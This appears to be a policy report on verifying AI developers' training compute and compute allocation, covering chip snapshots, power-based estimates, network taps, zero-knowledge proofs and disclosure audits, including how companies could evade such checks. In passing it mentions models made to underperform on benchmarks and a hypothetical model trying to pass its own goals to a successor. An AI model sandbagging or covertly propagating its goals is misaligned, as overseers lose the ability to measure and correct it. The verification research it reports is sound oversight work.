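Regulators could ask owners to declare their clusters instead of searching for them. The 2023 executive order required companies to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The EU would need a much lower limit, because about 3,200 H100s at 40% utilisation could pass 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A cluster of that size would use only 4.5 MW, too little for a satellite to find reliably. The regulator could check these declarations against sales records if chip vendors had to report large orders, as Erben and colleagues suggest.

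Epoch AI estimates that its public map includes 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A regulator with a small budget could therefore start with a list of the owners of most of the largest sites, but it would often have to ask who was renting them.

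### Scores that are too high

A regulator can also test the finished model. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so Erben and colleagues suggest estimating the compute used to train a model from its scores. They think this could help with spot checks on models that developers report as clearly below the threshold.

Anyone with access to the model can run the tests, wherever the developer trained it and whoever owned the chips, but they give only a very rough estimate of compute. If better methods let developers reach the same scores with a third of the compute they needed a year earlier, a regulator using last year's models for comparison would overestimate a new model's compute threefold. That error is larger than the roughly 1.7-fold gap between 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25, so an honest developer with good methods could look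 more suspicious than the dishonest one.

Distilled models would also set off false alarms, though these could still be useful if they led the regulator to a large teacher model the developer had never declared. The check can also miss violations, because a developer can make a model underperform and outsiders can't test models the developer uses only internally.

### Employees who know

Employees of the developer or a cloud company may know things that bills and satellite images can't reveal, such as how many tokens a model was really trained on or what the chips were used for in a given week. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower directive, which protects people from retaliation when they report violations.

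An employee's report can be wrong or malicious, and one engineer may have seen only part of a training run, so the regulator would treat the report as a lead. An employee who names a cluster and the dates of a run tells the regulator which bills and logs to request. Regulators can also interview staff without waiting for someone to come forward. Scher and Thiergart expect both interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that whistleblower programmes could still work if a developer split its training over small clusters, where satellite images and inspections are less useful.

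Whistleblowing probably works better against violations that more people know about. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting the violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is about 64% when 50 people know and about 10% when five do. These numbers are only illustrative, because real employees influence each other. An undeclared run on thousands of chips involves engineers, data-center staff and probably a finance department. Reporting 24% utilisation instead of 40%, and 15 trillion tokens instead of 25 trillion, might involve only the few people who prepare the filing, although anyone who worked on the run and later saw the reported figures could recognise that they were false.

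## Checking compute at the chips

Bills, meters and satellite images show how much a set of chips could have computed, but not what the chips were working on. To find that out, a verifier can place instruments beside the chips, change their software or hardware, or repeat some of their work. No AI law in force requires any of these methods. Researchers have mostly designed them for treaties between rival states, in which the verifier can't count on goodwill and the developer won't hand over its secrets.

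### Snapshots of the model

One of the first detailed designs came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from the company DeepMind). It works in four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip freezes it briefly, copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's own storage, and computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string that acts as a fingerprint, because nobody can feasibly find other data that gives the same one. The verifier later gets the hash but not the weights.
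2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of every run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. For each hash, it has to declare the matching transcript.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The verifier tests whether the declared transcript would really have produced the weights behind the hash. If so, the transcript shows how much compute the run took.

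The design relies on a model's weights at any moment depending on all its earlier training. A single chip holds millions or billions of weights, and Shavit thinks it would be very hard to invent a second training history that ends in the same values, though he calls this plausible rather than proven. If he is right, the verifier can also check rules about things other than compute, such as whether the training data included code for cyberattacks.

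The inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a prohibited run. Let C be the number of chips the developer owns, n the number it used for the run, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and T the number of days between rounds of inspection. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence is

q = (n / C) × (1 − e^(−f × T))

and for a chance p of catching the run, the inspectors have to examine

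s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips while it lasts.

Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer with 100,000 H100s trains a model past it, using another 10^25 FLOP over the next 90 days. At full speed, this takes about 1,290 chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and inspectors come every 30 days, a chip used for the run has a 95% chance of holding a relevant snapshot, so q is about 1.2%. For a 90% chance of catching the developer, the inspectors have to examine about 190 chips in total, or 62 a month. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, the run would need 2.5 times as many chips, and examining about 75 in total would be enough. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the developer, because the run then goes through more rounds of inspection.

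This calculation excludes the first 10^25 FLOP of a run because a snapshot from that stage looks the same as one from a legal run. The guarantee therefore begins at twice the limit. A verifier that wants it to begin at 10^25 has to plan for half that limit and inspect about twice as many chips.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could do this for the whole world, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections per inspector per year. With the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, the same calculation gives about 470 inspectors, which would still make for a small agency.

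The bigger difficulty is making sure the chips' logs are accurate. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. An owner with unlimited physical access can also defeat a chip's protections, so Shavit wants inspectors to look for damage. And scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, which the logging software can't reliably distinguish from training. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner agrees to have monitored.

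### Re-running parts of a training run

In the fourth step, repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so a scheme called proof of learning has the verifier repeat only a short stretch. The verifier starts from one saved version of the weights and compares the result with the next saved version.

Suppose the developer's transcript divides a run into 10,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 300 of them at random, using 3% of the original compute. If the developer invented 1% of the stretches, the verifier has a 95% chance of checking at least one of them. If it invented only one stretch, the chance is 3%. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a largely fictional transcript, which a developer would need to pass off one large run as another.

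Repeating a calculation on AI chips doesn't always give the same result, though. The chips round as they add, and the order of the additions can vary between attempts, so the rounding varies too. If the verifier accepts small differences, it leaves some room for a false transcript. The developer can instead fix the order of the calculations, but this slows training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s.

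The developer may also fill a transcript with code and data it designed to pass the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, lists detecting such material as an unsolved problem.

### Accounting for all of the chips' work

Confirming that a declared run took place doesn't rule out a second one on the same chips. Compute accounting is meant to rule that out as well. The verifier re-runs samples of the declared work to confirm that it is real, uses sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing the chips did in total, and checks whether that total matches the declared amount. If it does, the chips had no time left for anything else.

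Even when a developer reports honestly, its chips do more computation than it has to declare. Recomputation, which saves memory by repeating calculations, can turn a declared 10^25 FLOP into 1.33 × 10^25 on the chips. Repeating steps after hardware failures and testing the model during training might add another eighth to that, for a total of 1.5 × 10^25.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, and sensors indicate that they performed 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, or 40% of what they could do at peak speed. The developer declares a training run of 1.0 × 10^25 and says that answering customers took another 1.6 × 10^25. Two very different accounts fit these figures:

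| Work (10^25 FLOP) | Honest developer | Developer with a hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Repeated work and tests | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answering customers | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Undeclared training | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The hidden run in the last column is half the EU threshold. If a developer hid a run that size every quarter, its undeclared training would total 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

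The drawback of the Commission's decision to leave recomputation out of a model's total is that the chips perform operations that appear in no declared figure. A regulator could ask for two figures, one that leaves out recomputation and one that counts every operation the chips perform. It could check the second by re-running a sample of training steps on the same kind of chip, using the developer's code, and measuring how many operations they take. That would show whether the code really recomputes anything.

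Some slack would remain because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A developer may report 40% utilisation for a run that could have reached 50% if it were well organised. A fifth of the work the chips could have done is then unaccounted for, and the cause could be poor engineering or an undeclared job. The verifier needs to estimate how fast a given workload could have run on a given cluster and how much power it should have drawn. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats making these estimates as an open research problem too.

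Accounting can't be more precise than the sensors. If the sensors can be wrong by 10%, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in the example above could go unaccounted for even if the developer documented its repeated work perfectly.

### Estimating compute from power

In 2026, a research fellow measured how large this error is in practice, though only on very small machines. The method converts energy into operations:

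training compute ≈ (E − P × t) / e

E is the energy the chips used beyond what they draw when idle, P is the extra power any job needs regardless of how much it computes, t is the job's length, and e is the energy per operation. The fellow determined P and e from training jobs with known totals, then tested the formula on other jobs. In this set-up, the verifier sees the readings but none of the developer's code.

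The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer that Nvidia sells for small projects, to run 21 short jobs that imitated language model training. Estimates based on power and memory activity were off by 4.5% on average. But when the fellow repeatedly split the jobs at random into 14 for calibration and 7 for testing, 59% of the splits had at least one test job with an error above 10%.

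The second experiment used two of Nvidia's V100 chips, an older model that developers once used to train leading systems. It covered 88 kinds of job and added a third reading, traffic between the chips. The median error was 15.1% with all three readings and 12.9% with power alone, so the extra readings made the formula slightly worse. This is encouraging for regulators because a power meter is much easier to install than the other instruments. A small neural network that combined all the readings reduced the median error to 10.4%.

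The fellow then designed jobs to mislead the estimator. The median error rose to about 25% under the most effective approach, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. The neural network, which was the most accurate method on ordinary jobs, was also the easiest to mislead. A separate program for detecting where one job ended and the next began also made serious mistakes.

An error of 41% would make a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP look like 0.94 × 10^25, just below the EU threshold. To avoid missing runs above the threshold, a verifier would have to investigate every run estimated above 0.59 × 10^25, and many of those would be legal. For a run ten times the threshold, the error would hardly matter.

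The tests were much smaller and simpler than training in a real data center. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 8,000 times as many chips, which were two generations newer. The test jobs trained on random text, and the estimator never had to separate several jobs running at once. The readings came from the chips themselves, and the fellow assumed the developer couldn't alter them, whereas a verifier would need its own meters. The same person designed both the estimator and the attacks on it. An independent team might have found worse failures, or might have struggled without inside knowledge of the estimator.

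### Recording the traffic between chips

A verifier that also records the data passing between chips learns much more than their energy use. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published to invite criticism, describes how this could work between hostile states.

A network tap copies the signals on the cables that connect the servers. It computes hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the verifier, while the developer stores the traffic itself. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to enter the matching traffic into a sealed computer system with no outside connection. This system repeats the calculation and reports only what both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the chips were running an approved model. If the developer had altered the stored traffic, it would no longer match the hashes.

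The draft aims for a monitoring system that governments could add to existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. Because neither country would trust the other's electronics, the draft calls for several very simple taps from different suppliers on each cable, and for guards and cameras around the equipment.

Model weights are easier to keep secret than other information because they are so large. If the sealed system could leak at most 1,000 bits a second, copying a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years. A new training method or a customer's private message might fit into a few thousand bits, which could leak in seconds.

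Taps on the network cables also miss data that chips in the same server exchange over internal links. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore predicts that the strongest versions will need redesigned hardware around the chips.

A mismatch between a hash and the stored traffic doesn't prove that anyone cheated, either, because a stray particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and software has faults. The agreement will collapse under false alarms if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every technical excuse would make cheating safe. The draft proposes that the two sides first test the system to find out which faults are common, then agree on a procedure that reveals more information at each stage until they know the cause, though it doesn't yet specify that procedure.

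Its author also expects that checking the total training compute, or how compute is split between training and serving customers, won't be enough to expose secret AI development. The draft therefore proposes collecting evidence about every piece of work the chips do. That is far more evidence than the EU or California would need to enforce a compute threshold.

### Chips that sign their own records

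The chips themselves could also provide evidence of what they are running. Some AI chips already contain a secret key, installed by the manufacturer, that they can use to sign a statement of which software they are running. The verifier checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer. A related feature, a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of the chip whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), the start-up Lucid Computing is building software for this protected area that can detect whether a chip is running a particular model or training one and gives outsiders only a yes or no.

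Signed records could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, because they come from the chip that does the computation. For example, they would largely remove the guesswork about repeated operations. But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, everyone else in the supply chain, and the chip's ability to resist tampering by an owner who can take it apart. Rival states are unlikely to trust any commercial supplier that much, according to the working draft on network taps.

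The European Commission has less reason than a rival government to suspect the chipmaker of helping a company lie about its training compute, and the company probably lacks an intelligence agency's skill at attacking hardware. Signed records may therefore be useful under one country's laws, or among allies, long before they can support a treaty. The records would still require suitable chips, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing, certifying and installing new hardware for verification would take six to ten years.

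### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is data that lets a verifier confirm that someone did a computation as stated, without seeing its private inputs. A developer could use one to prove that it trained a model with a certain amount of compute while keeping the weights and training data secret. The verifier relies on mathematics rather than on a chipmaker's key.

The difficulty is how much computing the proof takes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. At that rate, the proof for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Proving even one step of a million-step run would take half as much computing as the whole run.

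Proving inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, now takes much less computation than it used to. In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prototype took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. A proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. If a verifier asked for proofs of one reply in 10,000, chosen after the developer had committed to all its replies, the proofs would add less than 1% to the chip time used for inference.

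FlashProve could help show that a site approved only for serving customers was doing so, though it doesn't measure training compute. Anthropic says such proofs could help check limits on the pace of AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). The prototype works on a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while most services use numbers with decimal points. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference fully matched what the whole-number version would have chosen. A provider would have to switch to that version or accept a looser check.

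Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid both problems for training. Their design combines zero-knowledge proofs with several of the methods above:

- Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a description of the model.
- During training, the chips publish hashes of their intermediate results, and network taps independently record hashes of the traffic between servers.
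- The verifier picks a step at random. The developer repeats it on ordinary chips and produces a proof that randomly chosen parts of the calculation agree with all the hashes.

The researchers estimate that training would cost 2% to 10% more, because the chips do the training as usual and the developer proves only small samples. For a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, that is $2 million to $10 million. Most of the added cost comes from making the calculations repeatable.

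Nobody has run the complete system, and parts of the estimate are optimistic. The researchers expect hashing the intermediate results to add 0.5% to 1.5%, but they have so far measured roughly 2% to 3.5%. With the measured figure, the total overhead would be about 3% to 12%. They tested repeatability on eight chips, and one common way of dividing a large model among chips currently loses 64% to 89% of its data transfer rate when the calculations have to be repeatable. The estimate also leaves out the overhead of producing the proofs.

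The design covers only the main training run of a "dense" model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or traffic inside a server. These gaps are serious because developers increasingly get new capabilities from reinforcement learning, and many leading models use a mixture of experts. The researchers say they can add them all without starting over. They list 13 open problems. The central one is matching the traffic on the cables to the quantities in the calculation. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029.

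*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting on AI verification, mentions a team at the University of Birmingham that is also trying to extend zero-knowledge proofs to training compute.

### Six layers and why their independence matters

Every method so far has gaps, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using several at once. It describes six "layers", each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

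| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Most detailed view of the work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Can fit existing chips | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Can fit existing chips | Unsolved problems in interpreting the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready to use | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
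| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Needs no permission | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of missing a violation, which is poor for a single check. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is

0.3^6 ≈ 0.0007

or about 1 in 1,400. If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three that rely on people, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If all six fail together, it is 30%, and the last five layers add nothing.

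Adding layers helps little if there is even a small risk that they all fail together. If one cause has a 5% chance of disabling all six layers, and the layers otherwise fail independently, the overall chance of a miss is about 5.1%. A seventh layer would barely change that figure, so the verifier would do better to look for the shared cause.

Some shared causes of failure are easy to identify. Data from both taps and sensors has to be analysed on a trusted set of computers, so an attacker who compromised those computers could defeat both layers. Whistleblowers and interviewees may all work under the same government and fear the same punishment. The RAND paper therefore calls the layers only "largely independent", and it does not test how independent they are.

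Some layers, such as taps on known chips, also can't detect anything at a site the verifier hasn't found. For a secret data center with unregistered chips, only the three layers that rely on people remain, and the chance of a miss rises to 0.3^3, or 2.7%, even if those layers are fully independent. This is why Shavit's design includes tracking chips from the factory onward.

### What was ready in 2026

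According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, but states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Engineers have begun to build parts of those layers. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026), an article in TIME, describes a small group working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. One of the companies involved is Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that uses network taps to record and re-run the work of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Other teams at the firm are still working on the design of the taps and the analysis of power readings. A rack holds a few dozen chips at most, while a large data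 center has tens or hundreds of thousands.

*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an appeal for more engineers to join the field, says that technical demonstrations are still at an early stage and that the field lacks people, money and coordination. A recruiting appeal has a reason to stress the shortage, but less invested observers reach a similar conclusion. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he isn't an expert, surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* and judged in December that the tools weren't ready to deploy. He thinks that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and check compliance with inspectors and satellites, and that the new tools would let the data centers start up again.

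The EU and California need less than the parties to such a treaty. They want to know whether a company's model exceeded a threshold, and they can fine a company that lies. A power meter accurate to within 25% can't settle a case near 10^25 FLOP, but it could expose a developer that understated its compute tenfold, provided the regulator also knew what else the developer had used the chips for.

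## Shares of compute as evidence of safety effort or restraint

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. Ten months later, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received that compute and had instead got far less, through an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Quartz added that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly kept turning down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

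Nobody had settled how to calculate the pledged 20%. One of Fortune's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the team would have had 20,000 chips throughout at 20% a year, but only 5,000 at 5% a year. The words "to date" also tied the amount to what OpenAI had in 2023. If it later had 500,000 chips, it could have met even the 20%-a-year version of the pledge with 4% of them.

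daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's real share at 1% to 2%. That is far below 20%, but if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it hadn't yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team. OpenAI later wrote that it continued to uphold the commitment, apparently counting safety work outside the Superalignment team. Outsiders couldn't check any of this without figures for the company's total compute and for the part it used for safety.

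A compute allocation disclosure, which reports how a company divides its compute among its uses, would supply those figures. It could also support a claim of restraint, since a company that says it has slowed its work on more capable models should be using a smaller share of its compute for that work. In 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board listed compute allocation among the things verifiers could check then or in the near future. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants companies to slow it down, published a detailed plan for doing so.

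### From job logs to a published table

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, made the case for regular disclosures that outside auditors verify. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how a company could produce them:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours it took, the type of chip and who started it. For a research job, the log includes the code, the datasets and any other jobs it launched. For a customer's request, it includes the model, the amount of text and whether the exchange feeds into training.
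2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI tools and staff then sort the jobs into those that improve models' capabilities and those that don't.
3. It estimates how much compute sat idle, for example in spare chips, chips under repair and new racks that haven't started work.
4. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, the likely error, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capability work.
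5. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The table below starts with Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure. The next column is the same except that the company relabels a project using 3% of its compute, such as training a model to find mistakes in its own reasoning, from capability research to safety research. The last column shows a company that has deliberately slowed down, and comes from the version that Larsen and Dean (2026) posted on the group's blog as *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

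| Use of compute | Example | One project relabelled | After a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 19% | 51% |
| Customers' work that feeds into training | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4% | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 61% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Customers' work that feeds into training counts toward capabilities, so the capability total is 66% in the original example, 63% after the relabelling and 20% after the slowdown. The relabelling lowers the capability total only slightly but raises "other research" by three quarters, so it most benefits companies that want to appear to do a lot of safety research. It could also help a company at 23% get down to a 20% cap by renaming one project.

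The 30 published descriptions would almost certainly include the relabelled project, because the company draws them in proportion to compute and this project uses three sevenths of the compute in its category. A project with only 1% of the category's compute would appear in about a quarter of the reports. But the company writes the descriptions, so readers would still have to recognise capability research described as safety research.

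Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives a rough breakdown of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, and an estimated 66% or more went to training, research and internal use. The breakdown is in dollars rather than chip-hours, and it doesn't separate safety research from capability research.

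A company's share of compute for research can fall while the amount rises. Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled in a year. If it had limited training, research and internal use to 20% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, it would still have spent $1.79 billion on them, compared with about $1.2 billion a year earlier. A cap on the share would slow research compared with having no cap, but a regulator that wanted to stop research from growing would need an absolute limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, mentions absolute limits but recommends percentages.

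Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their disclosures where false figures carry a penalty. They would start with the safety frameworks that California requires and move to financial reports or a new law as soon as possible. California's maximum fine is only $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute every half hour in early 2026. Dean and Larsen admit that executives could still lie and that staff could hide work from executives, but they expect the requirement to prompt a lot of internal checking because the chief executive and board would want to be sure that their figures were true.

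### The case that most restrictions need these accounts

Larsen and Dean would use the disclosures to enforce a cap on capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. Lifland makes the broader claim that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs verified compute accounts, unless the plan is simply to switch off the chips. His argument has four steps:

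1. Every such plan has to be able to limit something that goes into AI research. Even a rule that only requires safeguards needs a limit for companies that lack them, such as a ban on training large models until the safeguards are in place.
2. A company can evade any of these limits by misdescribing the work on chips that auditors can see, or by moving the work to chips that they can't see.
3. The auditors therefore have to confirm what the visible chips are doing and that the company isn't using hidden ones.
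4. To do both, they need verified accounts of how the company uses all its compute.

Suppose a law let companies use only models at least nine months old for their own AI research. An auditor would have to check that no internal job was running a newer model. A company might also try to get around the law by selling a friendly customer access to its newest model and having the customer do the research and share the results, or by using a competitor's newest model. The auditor would need to tell internal jobs from external ones and account for every chip, even though the law doesn't mention compute.

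The argument is persuasive about the need to account for every chip, but some restrictions don't require auditors to sort all work by purpose. If companies needed approval for large training runs, for example, an auditor would have to rule out unapproved runs but wouldn't have to decide whether a small experiment was safety or capability research. Lifland allows for this by calling the disclosures necessary "or at least highly desirable", and he says he has medium confidence in the overall argument. The AI Futures Project had also suggested in August that, if penalties were harsh, whistleblower protections and interviews might be enough to verify how a company allocates its compute.

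Lifland gives a separate reason to track research as well as large training runs. If a regulator delayed only the runs, researchers would keep finding better methods. The company could apply them all at once when it got approval, and the model might improve suddenly. Competitors might also steal the unused methods. To slow the research, a regulator would have to limit the many smaller experiments involved, and it would need the compute accounts to enforce that limit.

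### Research that improves both safety and capability

A lot of research makes models both safer and more capable. A model that detects its own mistakes is less likely to give dangerous advice and is also better at mathematics and programming. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend erring toward a broad definition of capability work. They want a definition that experts can apply without much disagreement, and under which limiting capability work slows AI progress even when companies rename or adjust their projects to avoid the limit. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all these requirements, but they reject that definition because they want companies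 to be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety research and on giving outsiders access to their models. If auditors found narrow safety research too hard to identify, they would consider counting it as capability work too.

A strict definition is harder to exploit, but it makes the published figures a poor guide to how much safety work a company does. A company could run several valuable projects with mixed benefits and still report only 4% for other research. Under a cap, these projects would also compete for compute with pure capability research, so the company might drop them.

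The AI Futures Project's August proposal would mostly remove the need to classify research. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions for secrets such as a model's design. The auditor would then mainly check whether the research was published, which is much easier to observe than its purpose. A company could still use this compute for capability research, but it would pay for all of that research and share the benefits with its competitors.

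Publication can also hinder safety research. A company may not want to test safety methods on its best models if the published code would reveal how it built them, and experiments on older models might be less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% if the rule worked. When it modelled the 25% minimum, it still assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of the company's compute directly for them.

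### Outside compute and customers' data

A company's disclosure can be accurate about its own chips and still leave out capability work. The company might pay a contractor to generate training data with AI, or to run a model on thousands of practice problems and return the best attempts. If the company did this work itself, it would appear under capability research, but if it buys the finished data, the work runs on the contractor's chips. A developer can use the same gap to keep synthetic data out of a model's training total. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly in their disclosures that they don't outsource capability work this way, so that the disclosure would at least be false if they did. Under the August proposal, companies would agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside.

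Compute used to serve ordinary customers can also contribute to capabilities, because it helps produce training data when a company trains on their conversations. In the slowdown example, 51% of compute goes to serving customers without feeding into training. If the company began training on a quarter of that work, about 13 percentage points would move into the capability total, raising it from 20% to 33%. The chips would be doing the same work, so a power meter or a count of chip-hours wouldn't show the change. The auditor would have to trace which data went into the next model.

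Some customers have contracts under which the company keeps no record of their conversations, so the log Dean and Larsen propose would have no transcripts for them. The lack of records makes it harder for the company to train on the conversations, but also harder for an auditor to discover that a supposed customer is doing AI research on the company's behalf.

### The estimated error of 6%

Dean and Larsen think the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a measurement from real audits. It depends on auditors catching the kinds of evasion that worry Dean and Larsen most, especially outside compute and misclassified research, which can happen without anyone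 deliberately lying. Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

If the estimate means an error of six percentage points of a company's total compute, an audit that accurate could confirm a large slowdown. A company that claimed to have cut capability work from 66% to 20% might really be at 26%, which is still a big reduction. But a company that reported exactly 15% under a 15% cap could really be at 21%, which is 40% more compute for capability work than the cap allowed. The error would also be larger than the 4% for other research in the first example, so the audit couldn't confirm that the company was doing any. The same audit could have settled whether OpenAI's team was getting 20% or 2%.

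Later debate has been more about whether to slow AI down than about this error. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, discusses the AI Futures Project's work on slowing AI and concludes that limits on compute would shrink the United States' lead over China but probably not eliminate it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published earlier, in August, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, conflicts with part of the plan. They would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, but they oppose legal mandates to publish general information about AI research and would limit mandatory disclosure to risk management. They might therefore accept the reallocation but want companies to publish the figures voluntarily.

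### Effort is not safety

A company can devote 20% of its compute to safety research that finds nothing useful, so even an accurate disclosure of that share doesn't measure how much the research lowers risk. The AI Futures Project calls compute shares an imperfect proxy for the goal of lowering risk. It thinks the best system would have independent assessors estimate the risk from each company's work and would require the company to keep that risk below a limit. It also warns that such estimates are subjective, that companies would press the assessors for lower ones, and that a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Auditors need much less judgement to check a share of compute, though it is a less informative measure of risk.

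Some of the most important safety decisions use almost no compute. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the AI Futures Project would want the company to withdraw the model until it had found a good remedy. That decision might appear in a compute allocation disclosure only as more idle chips.

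## Safety practices: documents, tests, audits and insiders

Outsiders depend on the company's documents and test results, and on people who have had inside access, to judge safety decisions that barely show up in compute records.

In 2020, OpenAI and its co-authors published a report on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can verify. Developers had begun to publish ethics principles, but users and regulators had trouble telling whether developers followed them. The report describes ten mechanisms. Some are technical, such as secure chips and precise measurement of a project's compute. Others are institutional, such as outside audits, red-teaming and sharing information about incidents.

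California's SB 53 relies mostly on the institutional kind. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then commissioned an expert report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 draws heavily on it, according to the law firm ZwillGen. But the final law requires less outside verification than earlier proposals did. SB 1047 would have required a third-party audit every year, and an earlier draft of SB 53 also included third-party assessments, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Under the final law, a large developer only has to disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

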